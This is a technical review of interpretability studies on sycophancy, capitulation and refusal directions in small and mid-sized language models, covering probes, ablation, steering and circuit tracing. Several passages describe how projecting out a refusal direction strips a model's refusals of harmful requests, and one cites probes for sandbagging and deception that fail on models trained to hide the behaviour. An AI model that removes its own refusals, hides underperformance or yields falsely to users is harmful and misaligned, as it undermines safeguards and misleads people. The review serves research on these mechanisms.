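A probe can predict whether a model will give in to a challenge only if it reads activations from before the model's reply. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for such a probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. They asked the models trivia questions and challenged each answer in four ways: with plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, and a claim that everyone else disagreed. When the first answer was correct, the two models switched to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of episodes, respectively.

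The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Models flip more readily on some questions than on others, so comparing flips with holds across all questions could yield a direction that represents the question's topic. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore used only questions that had produced both outcomes. For each question, they subtracted the mean hold activation from the mean flip activation, then averaged the differences across questions.

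In a pilot on Qwen with 26 flips and 26 holds from 13 questions, this direction reached an AUROC of 0.81. But the researchers tested it on the same examples they had used to compute it. Each activation has 1,536 coordinates, about 30 for every example, and the accidental features of each example enter the mean of its own class. This shifts the example's score towards that class even if the labels are meaningless. When the researchers held out all the examples from one question, computed the direction from the rest and repeated this for every question, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Holding out single examples would not have been enough, because examples from the same question share most of their text.

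The full validation protocol had four parts:

- Held-out questions: the direction never comes from the question it is scored on.
- Shuffled labels: the researchers permuted flips and holds within each question 20 times and reran the whole procedure. The real score had to exceed the mean of the shuffled scores by two standard deviations.
- Positive control: the same procedure had to find a direction that separates prompts with an objection from prompts without one.
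- Preset bar: the AUROC had to reach 0.70, a figure chosen in advance.

With the full data, Qwen scored 0.582, just above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.574, and Llama scored 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581. Both scores were well below the required 0.70. The plan allowed ablation only for a direction that passed, so the study includes no ablation experiments.

The positive control scored 1.000 in both models, but it is an easy test because a prompt with an objection is longer and has an extra turn. The perfect score shows that the code works, but doesn't show that it would find a faint direction. The null result therefore rules out a strong linear signal at this token in these two models more firmly than a weak one.

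### Eight models and three ablations

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) repeated the search in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They registered their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data, enlarged the pool to 568 questions, and wrote five versions of each type of objection so that no result would depend on a single wording.

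| Model | Questions with both outcomes | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | No |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | No |
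| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | Yes |

Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters reached 0.70. Most of the smaller models still exceeded their shuffled-label thresholds, so they carried a weak signal. The scores have no confidence intervals, and each comes from the model's best layer, with no correction for selecting that layer. Llama-8B's 0.710 is therefore not clearly above 0.70.

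Even the best score, 0.778, is far below the near-perfect separation that Genadi and colleagues reported. The results use different measures (accuracy and AUROC) and different models, but a gap this wide would be expected if one probe is applied to the prompt and the other to the reply.

The wording of the objections is a possible confound. Each question was paired with each type of objection once, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types. Qwen-7B flipped only after plain doubt on 49 questions, and only after the emotional appeal on 15. A probe that recognised only the type of objection would therefore distinguish flips from holds better than chance.

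Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether the main direction captures only wording by computing a separate direction within each type. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen-7B and were positive in every other model. This suggests that the main direction captures more than wording, although wording may still have raised the AUROC.

Aamir and Bin Adil ablated the direction by projecting it out of the residual stream at every layer, following Arditi and colleagues. They tested the ablation on questions they had not used to compute the direction. Because ablation can also change a model's first answer, they compared only questions that the model initially answered correctly both with and without it.

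| Model | AUROC | Questions | Flip rate before | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen-7B, flips fell by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. The share of episodes in which the model withdrew its answer without giving another also fell, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so it did not simply become more evasive. Ablation only partly silenced the capitulation, whereas it removed most refusals of harmful requests in the experiment by Arditi and colleagues.

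The study did not ablate random directions in Qwen-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil used the failed direction in Qwen-1.5B as a negative control, but its small effect there does not show that an arbitrary ablation in Qwen-7B would also have a small effect. An AI judge labelled which episodes were flips, and its labels matched one researcher's on 81% of 200 sampled episodes, all from two of the smaller models. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed about one label in ten, which matters for an effect of this size, so the researchers ran everything at 32 bits.

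The Llama result is harder to interpret. In both conditions, 13.3% of the responses degenerated into repetition because of a fault in the software required for the ablation. The experiment also lacked a refit check, so a new probe might still have predicted the flips. The ablated direction is an average of differences within questions, and removing it does not necessarily equalise the overall means of flips and holds. By the standards set out earlier for a silencing claim, Llama's unchanged flip rate is not evidence that capitulation in that model is independent of the information the probe detected.

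### Whether a better probe means a larger effect

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction has a causal role, but the claim rests on three models, and the data support it only weakly. If it were true in general, a developer could judge from the AUROC alone whether ablation would work.

The interval for Qwen-1.5B includes a drop of 4.8 points, so the ablation may have worked as well in that model as in Qwen-7B. The drop in Qwen-7B was 2.7 points larger, with a 95% interval from about 3 points smaller to 8 points larger if the two estimates are independent. The estimates also don't follow the predicted order, because Qwen-1.5B had the weakest probe of the three models but a larger drop than Llama-8B. By chance alone, the model with the best probe would show the largest drop one time in three.

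The contrast between Qwen-7B and Llama-8B is stronger. Their effects differ by 6.2 points, with an interval of about 1 to 11. But the models also differ in developer and training, and only one produced many degenerate responses. Any of these differences could explain the result just as well as the gap in AUROC.

Qwen-14B would have been a fourth case. Its direction passed at 0.720, so the registered plan required an ablation, but the researchers postponed it because of a spending limit. They predict that the ablation would have no effect. A more informative experiment would ablate directions from several layers of one model, such as Qwen-7B, and compare each direction's AUROC with its effect on flips. The theory section gives no reason to expect the two to match closely.

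### The attention heads revisited

Aamir and Bin Adil also tested whether capitulation is easier to read from attention heads than from the residual stream. In Llama-3.2-3B, which Genadi and colleagues also studied, the best of 672 heads had an AUROC of 0.650. With shuffled labels, the best head exceeded 0.655 one time in twenty, so the real result is compatible with chance.

The larger models gave a different result. The best head in Qwen-7B scored 0.840, above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.821. It failed the registered test only because of an additional threshold of 0.924, which was calculated as if shuffled scores followed a bell curve. They do not, and Aamir and Bin Adil advise others to drop that threshold. Without it, the heads pass in Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B, the same three models in which the residual stream passed. Probing the heads therefore revealed no signal in the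 models where the residual stream had failed, apart from a marginal pass in Qwen-3B that the researchers attribute to noise.

Aamir and Bin Adil failed to reproduce the attention-head finding for prediction before the reply, but they did not attempt steering, which was the main result of Genadi and colleagues. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. The heads involved may also depend on the form of sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that a generic objection recruits different heads from a stated opinion. Disabling heads can even increase sycophancy. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) disabled a group of heads that signals false statements in Gemma-2-2B, and sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%.

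### Steering that also suppresses justified agreement

A model that never changes its answer avoids capitulation but also rejects valid corrections. After an objection, the unedited Qwen-7B corrected 19.4% of its wrong answers and abandoned 18.3% of its right ones. An ablation that made it ignore objections would lower both rates. Aamir and Bin Adil measured the effect of ablation only on initially correct answers, so the ablation that improved Qwen-7B on those answers may also have made it correct fewer wrong ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes this trade-off and computes separate directions for yielding to pressure and for updating on evidence.

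*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) measured a related side effect of steering. The prompt asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a friend in a casual conversation, stated an opinion and asked whether the model agreed. On each of 25 topics, Buchan tested a statement and its opposite in separate conversations. If the model agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, it is following the user, whereas agreeing with only one of the two shows a preference of its own. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but usually rejected the reverse, so its agreement reflected a preference rather than sycophancy.

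Buchan counted a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, and seven topics met this criterion. To get a steering direction, Buchan took the mean layer 8 activation before disagreeing responses and subtracted the mean before agreeing ones. Buchan then added twice this difference to the model's activations as it ran.

Agreement on the sycophantic topics started at 93.2% and fell by 89%, while agreement with correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round, started at 95.7% and fell by 14%. The starting levels were almost the same, so they do not explain the larger fall on the sycophantic topics. Buchan also tried random directions on some of the items, which produced a gap of only 7 points between the two kinds of agreement, compared with 75 for the real direction.

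The direction thus affected sycophantic agreement far more than justified agreement, but it was not specific to sycophancy because the labels contrasted agreement of any kind with disagreement. The model's activations did differ between sycophantic and factual agreement. The main directions of variation in the two had an overlap of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random halves of the same data. But the steering direction overlapped about equally with the main directions of both.

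How much steering reduced agreement with correct statements depended on the prompt. Without the instruction to act as a friend, sycophantic agreement fell to 5% before any steering. Steering at half the original strength cut agreement with correct statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the friendly prompt. A developer who measured side effects only in the setting that elicits sycophancy would underestimate them.

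Most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste. The unsteered model accepted fewer than 6% of clearly false statements, so the experiment could not show whether steering prevents agreement with falsehoods. It also did not test capitulation, because the user never objected to an answer.

### Agreement, praise, facts and opinions

Labelling sycophantic and genuine agreement separately might yield a more specific direction. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim, from genuine agreement, in which it repeats a true one, and from excessive praise of the user. In one example, the user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model either repeats this or gives the right answer. The team kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when no user had stated a view, so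 that ignorance would not be counted as sycophancy.

Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour from activations at the end of the reply. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers, which fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the claim is true, so the later separation may partly reflect how the model represents truth. They leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

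Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model repeat false claims more often, with little effect on the other two behaviours. Averaged over layers, the target behaviour changed 23 times as much as the more affected of the other two in Qwen3-30B, and 7 times as much in Llama-3.1-8B. The filter for reliable answers had left almost no sycophancy in the unsteered models, so these experiments show that steering can induce sycophancy but not that it can suppress it.

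On TruthfulQA questions, the unsteered Qwen3-30B agreed with a user's misinformation in 49.8% of cases. Subtracting the direction to suppress this behaviour lowered that rate by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by only 0.2 points. The paper reports an overall selectivity of about 26 to 1 on this test, but genuine agreement started at only about 6%. Relative to their starting rates, sycophantic agreement fell by 9% and genuine agreement by 3%, a ratio of 3 to 1.

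By the same measure, Buchan's steering had a ratio of about 6 to 1 (89% against 14%), so the finer labels did not make the reduction more selective here. They also gave a much smaller reduction than Buchan's steering did. The two tests used different models and questions, which limits the comparison.

The choice of layer may also matter. Buchan steered at layer 8 of 32, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that early layers represent agreement in general and only later layers separate the two kinds. Steering at a later layer might therefore be more specific, but Buchan found that it had almost no effect at layer 24.

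Vennemeyer and colleagues also projected each behaviour's directions out of stored activations. Scores for that behaviour fell to chance, while scores for the others remained mostly intact. The drop was almost guaranteed, because the removed directions included the one that produced the scores. The team did not test whether removing the directions stopped the model from being sycophantic, so the result is not evidence that ablation silences the behaviour.

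Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared how models give way to users on facts and on opinions. A separate model wrote the opening of each conversation, including the assistant's first answer, and Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B wrote the next reply after the user objected. The table shows the largest change in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points, over a range of steering strengths.

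| Behaviour and steering direction | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy, factual direction | 68 | 22 |
| Factual sycophancy, opinion direction | 64 | 11 |
| Opinion sycophancy, opinion direction | 80 | 59 |
| Opinion sycophancy, factual direction | 82 | 19 |

In Gemma, the directions for factual and opinion sycophancy each controlled both behaviours, and their cosine similarity was 0.84. In Llama, each direction worked best on its own behaviour, and the cosine similarity was −0.11. When a probe trained on factual disputes was tested on opinions instead, its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.91 in Gemma and from 0.91 to 0.61 in Llama. A monitor based on this probe could therefore miss most opinion sycophancy in one model and catch it in another.

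By the formula in the theory section, ablating the factual direction would leave 29% of the mean gap for opinions in Gemma and 99% in Llama. Baez and colleagues ran only steering experiments, so the effect of this ablation on behaviour is unknown. Their probes were applied at the end of the reply, and a classifier given only the words of the reply did nearly as well, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97. Much of what the probes detected was probably the wording of a capitulation.

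### Clamping features and editing weights

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared ablation with steering on the same features. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its responses in steps, from strongly rejecting the user's view to strongly flattering it, and selected sparse autoencoder features whose average activation rose steadily across these steps. They ablated the features by clamping them to zero, and steered against them by subtracting a fixed amount.

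An AI judge scored the responses to 50 scenarios from 0 to 1, with lower scores for less sycophancy. The best version of clamping scored 0.33, and the other four scored 0.42 to 0.48. Subtraction scored 0.37 to 0.42, and a written instruction not to be sycophantic scored 0.33. Scores had a spread of about 0.25 across scenarios, so the 0.04 difference between the best versions of clamping and subtraction could easily be due to chance. The comparison includes no score for the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much sycophancy any method removed.

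Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, edited the model's weights instead of its activations. A weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple parts, its singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u's are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the v's, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. For an input x, the matrix's output has component σ₁(v₁·x) along u₁. Shrinking σ₁ weakens that component, and setting σ₁ to zero would have the same effect as ablating u₁ from this matrix's output. Other layers could still write along u₁, so the edit is narrower than ablating u₁ throughout the model.

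In ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, Noël found a single MLP matrix in which compressing the dominant part lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Amplifying that part raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral inputs. Both effects are much larger than the 4.8-point effect of ablating the capitulation direction in Qwen-7B, but Noël tested whether a model disavows a fact once the user voices the opposite belief, not whether it drops an answer after an objection.

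In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël measured sycophancy with a forced choice between answers. If there were two options, a damaged model that chose at random would agree with the user half the time, so damage alone could explain a drop of up to 50 points, but not the largest drops. The edited direction came from the weights rather than a probe, so the result does not show that a sycophancy probe would have found it.

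The edit failed only in Mistral-7B. Noël had predicted this from the model's singular values, which suggested that many parts of the matrix contribute to compliance. Buchan's steering was also weak in a Mistral 7B model, where it lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%.

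## Studies that put refusal and sycophancy through the same tests

Ablation has worked better on refusal than on sycophancy, but the experiments used different models, directions and scoring, any of which could explain the gap. Studies that test both behaviours in one model reduce that uncertainty. A forum study from April 2026 ablated two kinds of direction, and a circuit study from September 2026 traced how a model produces and uses its refusal and sycophancy directions.

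### Three tests for two kinds of direction

The forum study, *A Necessity Check for Linear Safety Probes*, was written because researchers usually extract a direction and steer with it without testing further. Its author computed directions for refusal and sycophancy by difference in means and by logistic regression, then tested whether each could detect, steer and silence the behaviour. Detection had to work on held-out examples, and stronger steering had to make the behaviour steadily rarer. To test silencing, the author ablated the direction at every token.

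According to the post, every direction reached an AUROC of at least 0.91 and steered the model. The ablation results were mixed. The last two columns of the table are for an adjusted mean difference, which the author calls "whitened".

| Model, behaviour and layer | Difference in means silences | Logistic regression silences | Cosine of plain and whitened | Effect of whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
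| Llama-3, refusal, 12 | Yes | Yes | 0.92 or more | Slightly weaker |
| Gemma-2, refusal, 18 | No (+3 points) | Yes | 0.54 | −17 points instead of +3 |
| Llama-3, sycophancy, 12 | Yes | No | 1.00 | None |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, refusal, 14 | No (AUROC 0.49) | No, at 3 of 4 checkpoints | 0.12 | No figure given |

Llama-3 is the only model in the table with results for both behaviours. Difference in means silenced both at the same layer, so this comparison provides no evidence that sycophancy is harder to silence. By contrast, ablating the capitulation direction in Llama-3.1-8B left the flip rate unchanged. The post does not specify which form of sycophancy it measured, and ablating a direction for echoing opinions could have a different effect from ablating one for dropping correct answers.

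Ablating the direction found by logistic regression silenced refusal in Llama-3 but not sycophancy. The erasure theorem allows for this, because projecting out a logistic direction usually leaves part of the gap between the class means. Without a check on whether a new probe trained after the ablation can still detect sycophancy, the result doesn't show that the behaviour was independent of what the original probe detected.

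The same failure is evidence against judging a direction's causal role by its AUROC. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that some accurate-looking probes steer weakly because they only just beat chance, and that better probes would steer more strongly. Their best direction had an AUROC of 0.778. The logistic probe for sycophancy in Llama-3 had an AUROC of at least 0.91, if the post's general claim holds for it, but ablating its direction had no effect.

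The table contradicts that general claim. An AUROC of 0.49 is no better than guessing, so the Mistral mean difference failed the detection test as well as failing to silence the behaviour. It is therefore not an example of an accurate probe without a causal role. The post also mentions four model families, but its table lists only three. It reports the size of only two ablation effects, both in Gemma-2, and gives no interval for either. It does link to code for the two experiments it draws on.

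### The 0.80 rule

The author blames the failures of difference in means on confounds, such as formality or sentence length, that vary within each class and also differ between the classes. To correct for them, the author proposes finding the direction p along which activations vary most within the classes, projecting it out, and recomputing the mean difference. This removes only one direction, whereas full whitening would rescale the activations to have equal variance in every direction.

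The diagnostic is the cosine between the plain mean difference d and the adjusted one, d′ = d − p(p·d). If the adjustment is a simple projection, the cosine depends only on the angle between d and p:

cos(d, d′) = ‖d′‖ / ‖d‖ = √(1 − cos²(d, p))

The cosine is therefore low when most of the gap between the classes lies along p, the direction of greatest scatter. Mistral's cosine is 0.12, which means that 99% of the gap's squared length lies along p. The share is 71% at a cosine of 0.54, 15% at 0.92, and zero at 1.00.

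The author turns this into a procedure for a set of labelled examples:

1. Compute both mean differences and the cosine between them.
2. Choose the plain direction if the cosine is at least 0.80, and the whitened one otherwise.
3. Project the chosen direction out at every token and calculate a 95% interval for the change in the behaviour.
4. Accept the direction as causal if the whole interval lies on the expected side of zero. Otherwise, raise an alarm that no linear direction at this layer silences the behaviour.

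The author reports that across 22 cells (presumably combinations of models, behaviours and training checkpoints), the procedure found all 17 existing causal directions and correctly raised an alarm in the other five cells.

The author chose the threshold after seeing these results. The cosines fell into two groups, with none between 0.55 and 0.92, so any threshold in that gap gives the same choice in all 22 cells, and the data can't show what happens to a model with a cosine of 0.7. The author acknowledges this and says that the claim that the threshold transfers to other behaviours deserves the least confidence.

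Even with a threshold fixed in advance, 22 correct results out of 22 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 85%, and cells from the same model are not independent. The count is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the cosine is used only to choose which of two directions to ablate. It doesn't predict whether ablation will work, which step 3 tests directly. When the cosine is close to 1, the two directions are nearly the same, so either should pass. Only the cells with low cosines test the rule, and the post does not report how many there are.

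The evidence does not fully support the alarm, because the procedure ablates only one direction. In Gemma-2, ablating the direction found by logistic regression silenced refusal, but the procedure never tries that kind of direction. In Mistral, ablating the logistic direction failed at three of four checkpoints and presumably worked at the fourth. Wollschläger and colleagues searched directly for causal effects and found cones of refusal directions, which one failed ablation cannot rule out.

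*Probing Is Not Enough*, another forum proposal for auditing probes, uses a more cautious label. It classes a probe without causal tests as having "insufficient evidence", which doesn't mean the probe is useless. A failed ablation without a refit check deserves the same label. An accepted direction also needs more support, because the procedure, as the post describes it, doesn't compare the direction with random ones or check that the model still writes coherently.

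### Whether confounds explain the failures

In the author's account, the mean difference is the sum of a causal part and a confound part. If the confound part is much larger, projecting out the mean difference removes the confound but leaves the causal part mostly intact, so the behaviour persists.

This conflicts with the erasure theorem, at least for the examples used to compute the direction. Suppose that coordinate 1 drives refusal and coordinate 2 records formality. Harmless prompts have mean (0, 0) and harmful prompts have mean (1, 3), so the confound makes up 90% of the gap's squared length. Projecting out d = (1, 3) changes coordinate 1 of any prompt to

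x₁′ = 0.9x₁ − 0.3x₂

For the average harmful prompt this is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, the same as for the average harmless one. The causal gap is therefore zero, even though the confound is large. The projection closes the gap by subtracting some of the formality from the causal coordinate, which works only as long as formality and harm are correlated.

Harmfulness and formality need not go together in the prompts used to test the ablation. A harmful but informal prompt at (1, 0) ends up at 0.9 on coordinate 1 and keeps most of its causal signal. A harmless but formal prompt at (0, 3) ends up at −0.9. The author's account can be right if the confound and the cause vary separately in the test prompts, for instance because those prompts are less uniform in style than the calibration prompts. The post gives no evidence that they do. One could check this directly by ablating the plain direction and measuring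 the remaining gap between refused and answered test prompts along the whitened direction.

The account also starts from the claim that the class means give the best classifier only when the two classes have the same covariance. Even with equal covariance, the plain mean difference is the best direction only under a further condition on how the activations scatter, as the theory section explained.

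A confound is unlikely to explain the Mistral result. A confound differs systematically between refused and answered prompts, which would help a probe tell them apart, so a direction that consisted almost entirely of one should score well above 0.5 on similar prompts. An AUROC of 0.49 looks more like noise. With n examples in each class, the two means differ by chance by about σ√(2/n) along a direction with standard deviation σ. For σ = 50 and n = 100, that is about 7, which could outweigh a real gap of 1 or 2 along a direction with a smaller standard deviation.

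Logistic regression has the opposite weakness. If its penalty is too small, it can rely on low-variance directions. Emneby and colleagues call a heavily weighted direction "dead weight" if it barely affects the model's output. Dead weight might explain why the logistic direction for sycophancy failed in Llama-3, where the mean difference worked. However, the forum author tuned the logistic probes by cross-validation, which may have made the penalty large enough.

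Whitening would help in Mistral whether the unwanted component was a confound or noise. But it could also do harm if the strength of the model's inclination to refuse varies more than anything else within each class. In that case p is the causal direction, and projecting it out of the mean difference removes the component that causes refusal.

The Gemma-2 results are the best evidence that whitening helps, but chance could account for part of the difference between the plain and whitened directions. If each condition had 100 prompts and the model refused 90% of them before ablation, the 3-point rise in refusals after ablating the plain direction would have a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +11 points. The 17-point fall after whitening would have an interval from about 6 to 27 points. On those assumptions, the "wrong-signed" effect of the plain direction is best read as no effect,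 while the fall after whitening would be real.

The plain direction may have failed for reasons other than a confound. Setting a component to zero can leave activations on the refusing side of the boundary, as in the affine account of refusal. Later layers can also restore the removed information, a form of self-repair that the post lists among its limitations. Reblitz-Richardson's projection after a single layer of OLMo also raised refusals. Repeating the Gemma-2 test with each component set to its harmless mean would distinguish the zeroing explanation from the confound account.

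Confounds are common in safety probes. *Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence* examined probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and found that they performed worse after tokens that state the behaviour outright, such as instructions in the system prompt, were removed. The study also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74. These results make it more plausible that a probe's direction contains a confound, but they concern detection and don't show what ablating the direction would do.

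### Steering by the same two methods

Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared the same two methods in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, but by steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied deception, sycophancy and the recognition of high-stakes situations. To make the comparison fair, they scaled every direction so that a strength of +1 moved the average example without the behaviour onto the average example with it.

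Two tests measured the effect of steering. In the first, the steered model read a transcript and answered YES or NO to whether the behaviour was present in it. The score is 0 if steering leaves the answer unchanged and 1 if it moves the answer by the full difference between the two kinds of transcript. In the second, the steered model wrote its own reply, and a judge model rated the reply from 1 to 10.

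On the first measure, difference in means steered best for deception and high stakes, while the best direction for sycophancy came from a logistic probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Bajwa and Poesio describe this as a reversal, but it disappears when both methods combine tokens in the same way. When activations were averaged over tokens, difference in means moved the sycophancy score more than logistic regression, whose effect stayed within 0.07 of zero. The replies in the sycophancy data followed a template and differed mainly in the final answer, so averaging diluted the signal, while the attention probe could concentrate on the answer.

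That fits the forum study's Llama-3 results, where the mean-difference direction for sycophancy had an effect and the logistic direction had none. But Bajwa and Poesio only tried to induce sycophancy in examples that did not show it, and they note that suppressing it needs a separate test.

The two measures sometimes disagreed. On arithmetic questions, steering along the mean difference at +1 raised the judge's sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.42, while the score for reading transcripts fell to −0.92. Coherence, also rated out of 10, fell from 9.21 at +0.5 to 4.17 at +1. A reader who saw only one of these results could conclude that the direction controls sycophancy very well, that it has the wrong sign, or that steering along it makes the output less coherent.

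### Whether an angle can predict control

The cosine rule is appealing because it takes little compute and doesn't require generating any text. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested a different cosine with the same appeal, the one between a direction that detects a behaviour and a direction that controls it.

Researchers asked Gemma 2 2B about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated these questions from questions about real things with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things. Adding the difference-in-means direction to the activations made it decline even less often.

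To get a direction that controls the behaviour, Galeone and colleagues used the model's output weights, which hold one vector for each token. Adding a token's vector to the final activation makes the model more likely to produce that token. They averaged the vectors for openings such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for openings such as "Yes" and "The". The cosine between this direction and the difference in means was −0.06. For a detection direction also built from output weights, it was 0.12.

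The second cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models tested, but the models behaved very differently. Llama-3.2-1B, at 0.20, declined every question about a nonexistent thing. Galeone and colleagues also studied Gemma's tendency to wrap its output in code formatting, which they could switch off completely by steering. When they built the detecting and controlling directions for this tendency independently, the cosine was again close to that of two random directions. The angle therefore did not distinguish the behaviour they could steer easily from the one they could not.

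This shows that an angle can look informative across a few cases and then fail as a general predictor, so there is good reason to test the 0.80 rule on new models with the threshold left unchanged. The finding does not refute the rule, which compares two versions of a detection direction.

### Tracing a direction through the model

An ablation experiment doesn't reveal where a direction's component comes from or how it affects the output. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, looked for both in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They treated the model as a network whose nodes are attention and MLP outputs, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a set of these edges. For each behaviour they fixed a direction at one layer and searched for two circuits:

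- A reconstruction circuit consists of edges before the layer that produce the activation's component along the direction.
- A transmission circuit consists of edges after the layer that carry the effect of changing that component to the model's words.

The search compares a clean run of the model with a corrupted one. For refusal reconstruction, the clean run is the unedited model reading a harmful prompt, and the corrupted run has the refusal direction projected out. The method estimates from gradients how much each edge contributes to the difference between the two runs. The researchers then tested a candidate circuit in both directions:

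F = (circuit only − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

N = (clean − circuit removed) / (clean − corrupted)

"Circuit only" means the circuit's edges carry their clean values and all other edges carry corrupted ones, and "circuit removed" means the reverse. F tests sufficiency and N tests necessity. The researchers called a circuit faithful if F was at least 85%.

#### Refusal

The refusal direction was a difference in means at layer 15, chosen using Arditi and colleagues' causal criteria. A reconstruction circuit of 699 edges, 0.27% of the candidate edges, reproduced the component along this direction with an F of 98.8% and an N of 93.9%.

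For the main test, the researchers used the 3,000 highest-ranked edges. They measured refusal by its log-odds at the end of the prompt, which are positive when the model is more likely than not to open with a refusal. Removing the edges lowered the average from 4.943 to −9.734, while removing random sets of edges of the same size left it between 4.55 and 4.70. The researchers then kept the edges removed but restored one number per prompt token, the clean component along the refusal direction at layer 15. The log-odds returned to 4.099, so the share recovered was

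(4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 94.2%

with a 95% interval from 90.7% to 97.6%. Almost all of the damage had thus passed through this one component.

That result is less surprising because the search ranked the edges by how much they contributed to the component, so removing them was bound to remove it. The restoration also shows that the edges carried little else that mattered for refusal. The measure covers only the first word of the response, and Liu and colleagues found that neurons chosen by a similar measure mostly controlled the wording of refusals. The paper limits its claim to this circuit and this measure, and does not conclude that natural refusal is one-dimensional.

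The transmission test used complete responses. Without steering, the model refused 98.44% of 64 harmful prompts, and steering against refusal reduced this to 3.13%. When steering could act only through a chosen circuit of 8,000 edges, about 4% of the candidate edges, the refusal rate was 9.38%. Blocking that circuit restored the rate to 98.44%. Steering through a random circuit of the same size had no effect.

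#### Two refusal rates after projection

The paper reports two very different refusal rates for the model after projection, each from 64 prompts.

| Experiment | Prompts | Refusal, unedited | Refusal after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction edges | 64 | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| Circuits through layer 15 compared with direct circuits | 64 | 98.44% | 31.25% |
| Larger direct circuit | 16 | 100% | 0% |

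The main text does not explain the difference. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap between 4 refusals out of 64 and 20 out of 64 is 25 points, with an interval from about 12 to 38. If the true rate were 31.25%, a run of 16 prompts with no refusals would occur about once in 400 tries. The rates for the unedited model also differ, which suggests the runs did not use exactly the same prompts or generation settings.

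The 31.25% also looks odd beside another result from the second experiment. Corrupting only the edges of the two-stage circuit (one circuit before layer 15 joined to one after it) reduced refusal to 3.13%. Corrupting every edge should normally reduce refusal at least as much as corrupting some of them, yet full projection left ten times as many refusals. Possibly the projection in one of the runs covered the prompt but not the generated tokens, so the model could rebuild its refusal as it wrote. This can't be determined from the published description.

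The size of the gap between the paper's two circuits depends on the baseline. With equal numbers of edges, the two-stage circuit preserved 90.63% refusal, and a circuit traced directly from input to output preserved 51.56%. Measured from a baseline of 31.25%, they retained 88% and 30% of the effect. From a baseline of 6.3%, they would have retained 92% and 49%, so the two-stage circuit would still have done better, but by a smaller margin.

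#### Sycophancy

For sycophancy, the researchers gave the model the same questions under two instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and the other for the opposite. They computed one direction from the end of the prompt, at layer 15, and another from the average over the response, at layer 20. Steering with the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap in judged sycophancy between the two instructions. The response direction closed 21.0%, and both together closed 74.9%.

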